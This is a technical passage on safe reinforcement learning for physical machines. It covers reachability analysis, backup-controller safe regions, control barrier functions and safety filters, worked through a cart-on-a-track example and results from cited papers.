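At $p = 0.5$ m, this is zero at 1 m/s and $-0.22$ at 1.2 m/s, where the cart overshoots the end of the track by 22 cm before it stops.

Without a formula, a computer finds $V$ by dynamic programming. It sets $V_0 = \ell$ and then repeats

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u}\min_{d} V_k\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

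for every state on a grid. $V_k(x)$ is the best margin that the controller can guarantee for the next $k$ steps, so each sweep removes a few more states from the region. In this formula the disturbance moves second, with knowledge of the action. At 200 steps per second, the doomed state at 0.5 m and 1.2 m/s survives roughly the first hundred sweeps, since that is how long the cart takes to reach the end. After about 400 sweeps nothing more changes, because the longest possible stop takes two seconds.

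No other method gives such a strong result. The region is as large as possible, the guarantee holds for every disturbance within a given bound, and the same computation yields an action that keeps the system inside. The designer must supply the exact dynamics and the bound on the disturbance. A bound larger than necessary shrinks the region, and a later section gives the amount for the cart.

The main obstacle is again the size of the grid. With 100 values per variable, a machine with six state variables needs $10^{12}$ cells, and storing one number per cell takes about four terabytes. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used the grid approach in practice on systems with at most six dimensions. Some methods handle more dimensions by splitting the machine into smaller parts or by exploiting structure such as convexity,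 and a survey cited in the paper has examples with ten. These methods still need a model of the machine, and many machines lack such structure.

A coarse grid also makes the edge of the region less precise. The cart's grid covers speeds from $-2$ to 2 m/s in cells 0.04 m/s wide. Near top speed, a difference of one cell changes the stopping distance by 8 cm.

### Regions built from a backup controller

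A grid stores an answer for every state in advance. A running machine needs the answer only for the state it is in, and a simulation can supply that. The designer chooses a backup controller, a prediction horizon $T$ and a small *base set* $\mathcal{B}$ inside the allowed set, where a trusted controller can hold the machine indefinitely. Let $\phi(x,t)$ be the state that the backup controller reaches after time $t$ when it starts from $x$. The safe region is then

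$$\mathcal{C}_T = \{x : \phi(x,t) \in \mathcal{A} \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T, \text{ and } \phi(x,T) \in \mathcal{B}\}.$$

A state belongs to $\mathcal{C}_T$ if the backup controller can bring the machine from there to the base set within the time limit, without leaving the allowed set on the way. $\mathcal{C}_T$ is always control invariant, because a machine that starts in it can follow the backup controller to the base set and stay there, and every state on that route also belongs to $\mathcal{C}_T$. Nobody has to write down the set or its boundary explicitly.

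In the cart example, the base set is all positions at rest on the track, and the backup controller brakes fully until the cart stops. With a horizon of one second, the region contains every state from which the cart can stop without leaving the track and is moving at no more than 1 m/s. Its area is $11/3$, or 69 per cent of the maximum. A horizon of two seconds gives the whole area of $16/3$. A backup controller that brakes at half power needs twice the stopping distance, so its region has an area of only 3.77, or 71 per cent of the maximum, however long the horizon.

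A longer horizon enlarges the region but adds computation to every decision, so a better backup controller is a more attractive way to enlarge it. Designers often use a simple linear controller, which can recover from only a small part of the largest region. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train the backup controller by reinforcement learning instead. A run that reaches the base set safely after $N$ steps scores $\beta^N$, with $\beta$ below 1, and a run that leaves the allowed set first scores zero, so faster safe recoveries score higher. Near an equilibrium, a linear controller with a proven invariant set takes over.

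The learned part needs no proof, because a simulation tests its route from the current state before the machine relies on it. If training goes badly, the region shrinks, but the states in it are still safe. This is a considerable advantage over methods that learn the region itself.

Yun and colleagues tested the idea on a vehicle with three state variables that had to stay in a lane. In a check of almost five million grid points, the measure of recoverable states outside the base set rose from 0.23 with a hand-written backup controller to 0.33 with the learned one. On the one slice they compared, the region learned with a longer horizon covered 98.18 per cent of the largest region that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability found. They also tested the idea on a quadrotor with ten state variables, flying under a ceiling at 3 m. The share of task-relevant states from which it could recover rose from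 60 to 84 per cent, and from 35.5 to 69.3 per cent close to the ceiling.

The larger region also improved the policies later trained inside it, reducing the vehicle's sideways tracking error from 0.97 to 0.53 m. Learning the backup controller took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 for the quadrotor on a single graphics processor. The computation needed for the simulations grows at most with the cube of the number of state variables, so the method is feasible for larger machines. For ten variables, nobody can say how close the region comes to the largest possible one, because there is no grid solution to compare it with.

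All of this assumes that the simulation is accurate. The guarantee by Yun and colleagues applies to known dynamics without disturbances. If the cart's real motor braked 10 per cent less strongly than the model predicts, then from $p = 0.5$ m and 1 m/s, a state that is safe in the simulation, the cart would stop 5.6 cm beyond the end of the track.

### Where a trusted controller can recover

If a trusted controller brings the machine to the target instead of only stopping it, the controller's region of attraction, or an invariant part of that region, can serve as the safe region. The learner can take any action inside the safe region, and the trusted controller takes over at the edge.

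For the cart, the policy with friction, $u = -p - v$, provides such a region, the disc of radius 0.7. This disc lies within the allowed set, though a region of attraction need not. Its area is 1.54, which is 29 per cent of the largest safe region. It is smaller partly because safety is tied to one gentle controller and partly because the disc is a simple shape. However, the cart can get back to the midpoint from every state in the disc, which a large safe region alone does not guarantee. The trusted controller settles at the midpoint, but the learned policy may never do so.

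Control engineers can find such regions with sum-of-squares programming, which searches for a polynomial Lyapunov function and proves that it decreases. The computation required again rises steeply with the number of variables. In *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2021) regard more than six state variables as too many for the traditional methods. Other methods use Gaussian-process models to enlarge the region from data, as a later section describes.

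They avoid this by estimating safety from two or three numbers instead of finding the exact region. In an earlier version, *A General Framework to Increase Safety of Learning Algorithms for Dynamical Systems* (2020), Zhou, Oguz and colleagues chose those numbers by hand. They kept two of the twelve variables in a quadcopter's state, the angular velocities in roll and pitch. They divided the plane of these velocities into cells and gave each cell a probability that the trusted controller could restore a stable hover from there. At first only a small square around zero counted as safe.

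During training, the learner flies until the estimated probability falls to a chosen threshold. The trusted controller then tries to recover, and the result updates the estimate. In a worked example from the paper, a cell that starts at 0.8 drops to 0.59 after one successful recovery and one failure. The region grows cautiously until failed recoveries begin to show where its boundary is.

In simulation, the trusted controller recovered in 25 per cent of cases when loss of height was the only trigger for it to take over. When the estimated region was used to trigger the takeover, it recovered in 53, 77 and 91 per cent of cases at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. On a real quadcopter, it recovered in 89 per cent of cases at the 0.5 threshold, but there the learner commanded angles and thrust instead of motor speeds, which is safer. On a simulated humanoid, where the safety estimate used sixteen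 inputs, it recovered in 79 per cent of cases.

A failure rate of one recovery in nine is far from what a strictly safe region requires. Zhou and colleagues state that the framework suits only tasks that can tolerate a reasonable number of failures, because it discovers unsafe states by visiting them.

The later version chooses the two numbers automatically. Zhou and colleagues simulated 10,000 attempted recoveries of a quadcopter and measured how similar the trajectories were. They used t-SNE, an algorithm for displaying high-dimensional data, to place similar recoveries close together on a plane. They then trained a neural network to map any twelve-variable state to a point on that plane.

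Safe and unsafe states formed clearly separate groups. When states came from the whole range of motion, using two hand-picked velocities left many cells with a probability near 0.5, which doesn't help in deciding when to intervene. The "real" quadcopter in this test was a second simulation with 20 per cent less mass and about a quarter less lift than the first. If the mismatch between the simulation and the real system is too large, the learned estimates also drift towards 0.5.

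More data can't remove every error of this kind, because a map from twelve variables to two sends many states to the same point, and some of them may be safe while others are not. The method can give a useful probability, but a worst-case guarantee would require distinguishing those states.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

A neural network can represent the value function itself, so that the computer no longer stores a number for every cell. Reinforcement learning can train the network from recorded trials, without equations of motion. The sweep used on the grid is a poor training rule, though. In the limit of many sweeps, $V$ has to satisfy

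$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\},$$

where disturbances are left out for simplicity. The true value function is a solution, but so is the function that equals $-10$ everywhere, provided that $\ell$ never falls below $-10$. It declares every state unsafe. A grid computation avoids such false solutions by starting from $V_0 = \ell$, but a network that learns from its own estimates has no such protection.

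Fisac and colleagues (2019) restored a unique solution with a discount factor:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

Discounting makes training stable but gives the present margin extra weight, which can make unsafe states count as safe. For example, a cart at $p = 0.5$ m moving at 1.2 m/s is bound to crash, but at 200 steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$ its discounted value is about $+0.13$, so the state counts as safe. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the value is about $-0.17$, which at least has the right sign. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the general dilemma that a smaller factor stabilises learning, but only a factor close to one gives an accurate region.

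The number of dimensions in published results rose quickly once networks replaced grids. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists 18 state variables for the method of Fisac and colleagues and up to 112 for later methods, with laser scanner measurements making up much of the state. Most of these results are for systems with no disturbances or random ones. No listed result against a worst-case disturbance has more than ten state variables.

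Other methods use a model of the system to train the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation directly. The best known is DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021), which samples states, measures how much the network violates the equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. This requires accurate slopes of $V$, which are hard to learn where $V$ has a kink. Even the cart's value function has a kink, where the smaller of its two terms switches from one to the other.

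Two methods from 2026 avoid training on slopes. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) divides the prediction horizon into windows and trains them from last to first, freezing each one before starting the next. To find good actions, it simulates one step with each motor at its upper and lower limits and compares the values of the resulting states. It does the same for the disturbance. Testing only the limits makes sense when actions and disturbances enter the dynamics linearly, because the best safety action is then normally an extreme one, like the cart's full braking. In a system that acts in discrete steps, testing only the limits can miss the optimum.

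Lee and colleagues also work backwards, but change the rule for updating the value. With $V_{\text{next}}$ for the value function they have already learned for the following moment, the new one has to satisfy

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; (1-\beta)\,V_{\text{next}}(x) + \beta \max_u V\big(x + f(x,u)\,\Delta\big)\Big\},$$

where $f$ now gives the rate of change of the state, $\Delta$ is a short time and $\beta$ is below 1. The equation has a unique solution, because part of it is anchored to a function that is already fixed. No discount distorts the result. They prove that the exact solution approaches the true value function as the steps in time and space shrink, although the proof does not bound the error of a trained network in practice. Their dynamics contain no disturbance.

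Both methods check safety only over a finite horizon. A state can pass this check and still lead to a crash just after the horizon ends, so the region may not be control invariant. A two-second horizon is long enough for the cart, because every stop finishes within that time. If the time a machine needs for its slowest recovery is unknown, the designer has to keep extending the horizon until the region stops shrinking.

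The method of Feng and colleagues can use camera-like input. They trained a value function for racing cars on an overhead image of 128 by 128 pixels plus a few measurements, more than 16,000 numbers in all. With a safety filter based on this value function, a simulated car had no collisions on tracks it had not trained on, while the same driving controller without the filter crashed in 48 per cent of runs. A physical model car then completed ten laps without a collision using the filter, but hit something three times in its first lap without it. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because 50 simulated runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

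### Too small, or wrongly declared safe

An estimated region can leave out safe states, which gives the learner less room and may keep it from ever finding a good policy. It can also include unsafe states, so that the machine can crash while its safety system reports no danger. The literature has no fixed names for these errors. Feng and colleagues call an unsafe state that passes for safe a false positive, while *ConDR* (2026) calls it a false negative.

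When a network is trained on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, the effect of any remaining violation of the equation depends on its sign, according to *ConDR*. A positive violation pushes the learned value above the true one, so some unsafe states count as safe, while a negative violation only makes the region smaller. An ordinary training loss squares the violation and so penalises both equally. *ConDR* therefore tries to learn a function that lies below the true value.

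The choice of training data can have a similar effect. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2021), in *Data Generation Method for Learning a Low-dimensional Safe Region*, compared data sets on a three-link pendulum with six state variables. One contained states the pendulum tends to visit, which were mostly safe and near upright. Another covered the whole state space evenly and so contained many more unsafe states. When the real links were 10 per cent heavier than those in the model, the trusted controller recovered in 80.8 per cent of cases with the first data set, 91.0 per cent with an equal mixture of the two, and 99.7 per cent with the even data set. However, the even data set produced such a restrictive safe region that the final policy earned a lower reward, while the mixture allowed a policy as good as the one from the first data set.

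The size of a region is a poor measure of its quality. Feng and colleagues tested a quadrotor with thirteen state variables that had to fly through a gate within strict speed limits. A reinforcement-learning baseline classified 67.67 per cent of the state space as safe, but its own policy failed from every state they tried. The new method classified 3.73 per cent as safe. Few states are safe in this task because gravity forces the quadrotor to break its vertical speed limit from most random starting states, whatever it does. The new policy flew safely from 4.82 per cent of states, so the method's region left out about a fifth of them.

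For a fair comparison, each region was trimmed until tests on random starting states supported a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, with a confidence of $1 - 10^{-10}$. What remained of the new region covered 3.65 per cent of the state space. Nothing remained of the baseline's region, or of one learned by a refined version of DeepReach. This is strong statistical evidence, but it still allows one start in a hundred to fail. It also applies only to the simulated system and the test's distribution of starting states, which may not match a real flight.

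Error rates can also be misleading. In another test by Feng and colleagues, two cars had to pass each other at a bottleneck, and the learned policy failed in 286 of 100,000 runs. The false-positive rate, which is the share of failed runs that began in a state declared safe, was 100 per cent because the network had declared every starting state safe. Those declarations were correct, and the failures came from the policy's driving.

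Averages over the whole state space also hide errors near the boundary, where a safety system has to act, because few random states lie there. Lee and colleagues therefore drew the boundary on 100 two-dimensional slices and compared it with a reference solution. They tested their own method alongside the original DeepReach and two refinements of it, MPC-DeepReach and Steer2Reach. The table gives the share of states declared safe from which the learned controller fails. For the largest system, it also gives the share of slices on which the boundary has the wrong number of curves.

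| Method | Vertical drone: wrongly safe | Quadrotor, 13 variables: wrongly safe | Network, 40 variables: wrongly safe | Network: slices with wrong number of curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 81.38% | 3.71% | 6.60% | 58% |
| MPC-DeepReach | 1.41% | 0.14% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Steer2Reach | 2.58% | 0.20% | 2.53% | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.06% | 0.24% | 3.04% | 27% |

DeepReach classified almost every state of the drone as safe. This mistake was easy to see because the drone model is small enough to solve on a grid. The thirteen-variable quadrotor has no reference solution, so the only way to check its region is to fly the learned controller from many starting states. The forty-variable network is an artificial system in which one uncontrolled variable influences 39 controlled ones. It has a known solution because it splits into small parts, so success on it is weaker evidence that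 the method would work on a robot with forty tightly coupled variables.

By the usual measure, MPC-DeepReach is the best method on that network, with only 0.25 per cent of its safe states wrongly labelled. But it produced the wrong number of curves on 72 of the 100 slices, and on nine it produced no boundary. On those nine, a safety filter that relied on the learned function would intervene either everywhere or nowhere.

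## Keeping the learner inside the region

Every state in a safe region has at least one action that keeps the system there, but a learner exploring by trial and error may pick a different one. A safety filter corrects such actions before they reach the motor. Let $a$ be the action that the learner proposes and $u$ the action that the motor receives. In the general form given by Brunke and colleagues, the filter computes

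$$u = \arg\min_{w \in \mathcal{U}} \|w - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x, w, d) \in \mathcal{S} \;\text{ for every } d \in \mathcal{D}.$$

If the learner's proposed action keeps the system in $\mathcal{S}$, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest action that keeps the system in $\mathcal{S}$. The safety guarantee comes entirely from this constraint, so the learner can be any algorithm, even a network with random weights. A computer can rarely find the exact solution 200 times a second, so practical filters check a different condition, and they differ mainly in which one they use.

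### Switching to a backup controller

The simplest filter lets the learner choose any action inside the region and switches to a trusted controller at the edge. If the designer has a Hamilton-Jacobi value function, the trusted controller takes the action that raises the value fastest. For the cart, this means braking fully once $p + v^2/2$ reaches 1.

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gets the same effect without computing the region in advance. Each decision takes three steps:

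1. Simulate one step with the learner's action.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup controller for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated route reaches a set where the backup controller can hold the machine, without leaving the allowed set on the way, execute the learner's action. Otherwise execute the backup controller's action.

The states from which the backup controller passes this test form the region $\mathcal{C}_T$ of the previous section, with a horizon of $N$ steps. Bastani proves that a machine that starts in this region stays in it. The machine takes the learner's action if it passes the test and the backup controller's action otherwise, and either one leads to another state in the region. The learner regains control as soon as one of its actions passes, so if the backup controller slows a running robot down, the robot doesn't have to stop.

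Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that carries a balanced pole to the right and must keep it within 0.15 radians of upright. The learned policy and the learned part of the backup controller both trained on runs of 200 steps. In runs of that length, the learned policy was safe on its own, so the shield only reduced the distance travelled. In runs of 1,000 steps, the policy's probability of staying safe was essentially zero without the shield and 100 per cent with it. A variant whose backup controller could hold the pole near balance but not recover it from further away was just as safe, but the cart did not travel far.

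A single simulation can show whether a recovery will succeed only if the dynamics are known and not random. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, simulate many recoveries with random disturbances and fit a box around the states reached at each step. They accept the learner's action only if the planned route stays far enough inside the allowed set to leave room for these boxes, and ends far enough inside the final set. The recovery then succeeds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, apart from a probability $\delta$ that the sampling gave the wrong result. Both probabilities apply to a single check, so the risk adds up over a run, as it does with any per-step limit.

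### A limit on how fast the margin shrinks

With a switching filter the learner has complete freedom until the last moment and then none. A control barrier function $h$, which is non-negative exactly on the safe region, allows a gradual intervention. The usual setting is a machine whose rate of change is linear in the action, $\dot x = F(x) + G(x)u$, so that the rate of change of $h$ is linear in the action too:

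$$\dot h(x,u) = \nabla h(x)^\top \big(F(x) + G(x)u\big).$$

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s. By this theorem, the system stays in the region if and only if $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere on the boundary. Early control versions also required $\dot h \ge 0$ inside the region, which is too strict because it would force the cart to brake fully whenever it moved right, even at the left end of the track.

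The modern condition lets $h$ fall, but more slowly the smaller it gets. In every state some available action must satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\alpha > 0$ is a decay rate that the designer chooses. (Ames and colleagues allow any suitable increasing function of $h$ on the right.) If the two sides are always equal, then $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero but never crosses it. Any other permitted behaviour keeps $h$ at least as large, so a system that starts in the region stays there.

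For a cart moving right, $h = 1 - p - v^2/2$ is the length of track that would be left after an emergency stop. Its rate of change is $\dot h = -v - vu = -v(1+u)$, and the condition becomes

$$-v(1+u) \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad u \le \frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1.$$

At $p = 0.5$ m and $v = 0.8$ m/s, $h = 1 - 0.5 - 0.32 = 0.18$ m. With $\alpha = 1$, the action may be at most $0.18/0.8 - 1 = -0.775$, so the cart must already brake at over three quarters of full power. With $\alpha = 5$, the limit is $0.9/0.8 - 1 = 0.125$, so the cart may still speed up a little. At the edge of the region, where $h = 0$, the cart must brake fully with either value of $\alpha$.

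The rate also affects how early the filter intervenes. In the earlier example, the learner starts from rest at the midpoint and always proposes full thrust to the right. A filter with $\alpha = 1$ first reduces the thrust after 0.41 seconds, when the cart has moved 9 cm. With $\alpha = 5$, it does so after 0.82 seconds and 34 cm, and the last-moment filter does so after a full second. A high rate gives the learner more room but leaves less time to correct a mistake in the model.

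To find the nearest permitted action, the filter solves a quadratic program: it minimises $\|w - a\|^2$ subject to the linear constraint above. With a single constraint and no limits on the action there is an explicit solution. Let $\eta = \dot h(x,a) + \alpha h(x)$ be the amount by which the proposal meets the condition. If $\eta \ge 0$ the proposal passes, and otherwise

$$u = a - \eta\,\frac{G^\top \nabla h}{\|G^\top \nabla h\|^2}.$$

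For the moving cart, this is the smaller of $a$ and $\alpha h/v - 1$. In the state above, with $\alpha = 1$, a proposal of $+1$ becomes $-0.775$, while $-0.9$ is unchanged.

Ames and colleagues prove that any controller that meets the condition keeps the system in the region, provided that the controller's output varies smoothly enough and the slope of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary. Conversely, they prove that if a controller can keep the system in a closed and bounded region under the same assumptions, then $h$ satisfies the condition there for some increasing function of $h$, so the condition does not rule out any such region.

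The obvious choice of $h$ for the right-hand end of the track, $h = 1 - p$, fails because its derivative, $\dot h = -v$, does not contain the action, so the condition cannot restrict the motor. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) describes this in terms of *relative degree*, the number of times one must differentiate a constraint before the action appears. A limit on position has relative degree 1 for a robot that sets its velocity directly and 2 for one that sets its acceleration. In the second case, the designer needs either a function that includes velocity, like the stopping distance, or a higher-order version of the condition.

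### Searching for a safe continuation

At every step, a *predictive safety filter* searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the learner proposed. The predicted path must stay in the allowed set and end in a small terminal set where a known controller can keep the machine. The filter executes the first action and then plans again. If the model is right, a new plan always exists, because the rest of the old plan, followed by the known controller, is still valid.

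Brunke and colleagues describe a version of the filter that handles disturbances by using a feedback controller to keep the true state inside a "tube" around the plan. The filter tightens every constraint by the width of the tube, so the true state is safe whenever the plan meets the tightened constraints. The terminal set can start small and grow to include states from earlier successful runs.

The cart shows how a predictive filter differs from a switching filter. Suppose the controller makes only five decisions per second, and the cart is again at 0.5 m and 0.8 m/s with the learner proposing $+1$. Full thrust for 0.2 seconds would take the cart to 0.68 m and 1 m/s, and it would then overshoot the track by 18 cm even with full braking, so a switching filter brakes fully now. A predictive filter searches for the largest thrust that still leaves room to stop, and applies $+0.11$. At 200 decisions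 per second, both filters would allow full thrust for about another tenth of a second.

The search in a predictive filter takes a lot of computation. Bastani notes that earlier work focused on linear systems, where the search is tractable. Yun and colleagues, whose learned backup controllers appeared in the previous section, avoid the search by combining a backup simulation with a quadratic program. They simulate the backup controller from the current state and compute how a small change in the current action would shift each point on the route. Each point then gives one linear inequality for the action, of the same form as the barrier condition. The backup controller's own action satisfies all of them, so with exact constraints the program always has a solution inside the region. For their quadrotor, the program has four variables and 110 inequalities, and a decision takes 0.62 milliseconds.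 With two walls as well as the ceiling, there are 312 inequalities and a decision takes 0.82 milliseconds.

### A filter learned from random trials

These filters all use equations of motion. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn from data the one part of the model that their filter needs. Let $c(x)$ be a measured quantity, such as a position or temperature, that must stay below a limit $C$. A small neural network $g$ predicts how the action affects it one step later:

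$$c(x_{k+1}) \approx c(x_k) + g(x_k)^\top u_k.$$

The prediction is linear in the action, so the filter, which they call a safety layer, again has an explicit solution if at most one constraint is active at a time:

$$u = a - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{c + g^\top a - C}{g^\top g}\right\}.$$

They trained these networks, each with ten hidden neurons, on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, then added the layer to a standard actor-critic algorithm. In two simulated tasks, the agent set a ball's velocity to make it follow a target, in one or three dimensions. In two others, it fired a spaceship's engines to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena, and earned points only on arrival. Touching a boundary ended the episode.

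The safety layer had no violations in any of the ten runs of each task. A penalty near the boundary did much worse, and a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at all six penalty-zone widths the researchers tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the learner with the safety layer converged to a good policy, because the others kept crashing before they had found the target often enough to learn from it.

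The published counts come from the evaluation episode after each training episode. They do not include the random episodes used to train the networks, which could also end at a wall. On real hardware, the data from those random episodes would have to come from existing logs or from trials protected in some other way.

Predicting one step ahead also does little to stop an object that is already moving. Dalal and colleagues therefore make the safety layer react before the object reaches the wall, at a distance of 0.1 units for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship. On the cart's track, a 10 cm margin is enough only below 0.45 m/s. Dalal and colleagues limit their claim to systems in which actions have fairly short-term consequences, which excludes a fast cart.

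Brunke and colleagues tested the safety layer separately on a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay within position limits. They compared plain PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with a version that adds a penalty near the limits and a version that adds the safety layer. Each version collected more than nine hours of simulated experience and ran with ten random seeds. All three reached the same final performance. The penalty reduced violations substantially, and the safety layer reduced them further without slowing learning. However, the safety layer needed careful tuning of a slack parameter that sets how early it reacts.

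The researchers demonstrated their predictive filter separately, on a cart-pole run by a poorly performing PPO controller that broke the constraints on its own. The filter modified the controller's actions and kept the cart-pole within the constraints. It was most active near the constraint boundary. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and it does not show whether the predictive filter works better than the safety layer.

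### Training with or without the filter

A designer can train a policy in a simulator without a filter and add one before the policy runs on the real machine. This takes little extra effort and works with existing policies. But the policy then controls a different system from the one it was trained on, because the filter blocks risky actions that took effect in training. Filtering throughout training removes this mismatch, and it is the only option if the policy has to be trained on real hardware.

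The filter complicates learning, and the most basic problem arises when the algorithm records filtered actions as though the policy had chosen them. Suppose a policy draws actions from a normal distribution with mean $m = 0$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the filter caps them at $-0.775$. The simplest policy-gradient rule multiplies the reward for each action by (action $- m)/\sigma^2$ and moves $m$ in proportion to the average product. If every action earns a reward of $-1$, the average should be zero, since no action is better than another. But if the algorithm records the capped actions, every recorded action lies below the mean, so all the products are positive and the rule raises $m$. The policy then proposes more actions above the cap, although doing so earns no more reward.

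Recording the original proposals removes this bias, because the algorithm then treats the filter as part of the machine. But every proposal above $-0.775$ produces the same motion, so the reward doesn't depend on how far a proposal exceeds the limit, and there is no gradient to bring the proposals back down.

If the action has several components, a gradient computed through the filter is still useful, because the filter removes only the part of the action that points across the constraint and the learner can go on improving the rest. Yun and colleagues train their policies this way. Another remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to $\|u - a\|^2$ from the reward, which trains the learner to propose permitted actions itself. The penalty need not lower the best achievable reward, since a policy that proposes the filtered actions directly moves the machine the same way and incurs no penalty.

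A filter can also restrict exploration more than safety requires. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in ATACOM, a safety layer that turns each limit into a surface and lets the learner move along it. Near a limit, ATACOM shrinks motion both towards and away from it, so a robot close to a wall has difficulty moving away and learns slowly, especially in the first training epochs. They changed ATACOM to switch off a limit for any step in which the proposed action would not bring the robot closer to it. With a perfect model, the safety guarantee is unchanged, and learning was significantly faster in simulated robot tasks. The barrier condition for the cart doesn't have this problem, because it only caps the action from above and so never weakens the braking.

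Policies trained with a filter may come to depend on it completely. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from their trained quadrotor policy, the share of safe runs fell from 100 per cent to zero. When they instead trained without the filter and added it afterwards, all runs were safe, but the tracking errors were 41 to 45 per cent larger than with filtered training. Dalal and colleagues saw less dependence in the spaceship corridor, where the safety layer intervened less and less as training went on and the learner picked up the layer's evasive manoeuvres. The difference may come from the tasks, since the spaceship's target was away from the walls, while the quadrotor had to follow a loop that rose above the ceiling and so was always rewarded for pushing against the limit.

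### Whether safety has to cost performance

A filter restricts the learner's actions, so it cannot raise the best achievable return. Yun and colleagues prove that the best return stays the same if some optimal safe policy already satisfies the filter's constraints in every state of the region. A neural network that approximates a permitted policy well also still does so after filtering, because the filter leaves permitted actions unchanged and moving two actions to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them. Both results assume exactly known dynamics without disturbances, and neither guarantees that training will find the best policy.

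Whether the condition holds can depend on a single parameter. The fastest way to bring the cart from rest at the left end of the track to rest at the midpoint is one second of full thrust followed by one second of full braking. When the braking starts, the cart is at $-0.5$ m and moving at 1 m/s, so $h = 1$ and the barrier condition allows an action of at most $\alpha - 1$. With $\alpha = 2$ or more, the filter never changes this manoeuvre. With $\alpha = 1$, it starts to reduce the thrust after 0.73 seconds, although the unfiltered manoeuvre would stop the cart a metre short of the right-hand end.

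Experiments by Yun and colleagues show how large the drawback can be. In one task, a vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 m to each side while staying within 1.8 m of the lane's centre. In the other, the quadrotor had to fly a loop that reached 3.5 m while staying under a 3 m ceiling. Some tracking error was therefore unavoidable in both. They trained each method with ten random seeds and ran 1,000 tests per seed. The table includes two methods without a filter that keep to a cost budget, and two that add a penalty to the reward.

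| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian method | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
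| Barrier function filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Backup-based program, hand-written backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Backup-based program, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

A poor filter can perform worse than no filter. On the quadrotor, a high penalty without a filter gave a smaller error than any filter except the one with the learned backup, and its worst violation was 4 mm. The barrier function filter did badly because its higher-order condition could act only on the thrust and made no use of the quadrotor's ability to turn. But with a good backup controller, the vehicle tracked its path about as closely as the versions that kept leaving the lane.

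Model predictive shielding violated the safety constraint in 2.2 per cent of the vehicle's runs, by up to 0.67 m. Bastani proved the method safe, but only for a simulation in discrete steps that matches the machine exactly. Yun and colleagues attribute the violations to running the controller at sampled intervals in this test. They also chose the baselines and tuned their own method, so other groups need to confirm the ranking.

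Even a safe and accurate filter can create undesired equilibria, like those described earlier, that stop the machine from reaching its target. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by tuning the controller and the filter together. The method adjusts a linear controller, the decay rate $\alpha$, and the weights that determine which components of the action the filter changes most. It simulates the filtered system from many starting states and penalises distance from the target. Each update also ensures that the controller can still stabilise the machine without the filter.

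The test system was a point that moves in a plane and sets its velocity directly. Each training update used 512 random starting states. In the hardest test, the point had to avoid five elliptical obstacles inside a box. Before training, many trajectories ended at one of three undesired equilibria. After training, every sampled trajectory stayed safe and reached the target. The training procedure is limited to linear systems with linear controllers, so it does not cover cases such as a neural network flying a quadrotor.

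### When the dynamics and the limits are unknown

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with neither a model nor a barrier function. The machine has only a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. From these labels and the recorded motion, the algorithm learns a barrier function and a set of neural networks that each predict a probability distribution for the next state. A planner then samples possible action sequences, discards those that break the condition

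$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_{k+1})\big] \ge \kappa\, h(x_k)$$

at any predicted step, and picks the sequence with the best reward from the rest. At 200 steps per second, $\kappa = 0.99$ corresponds to a decay rate $\alpha$ of about 2.

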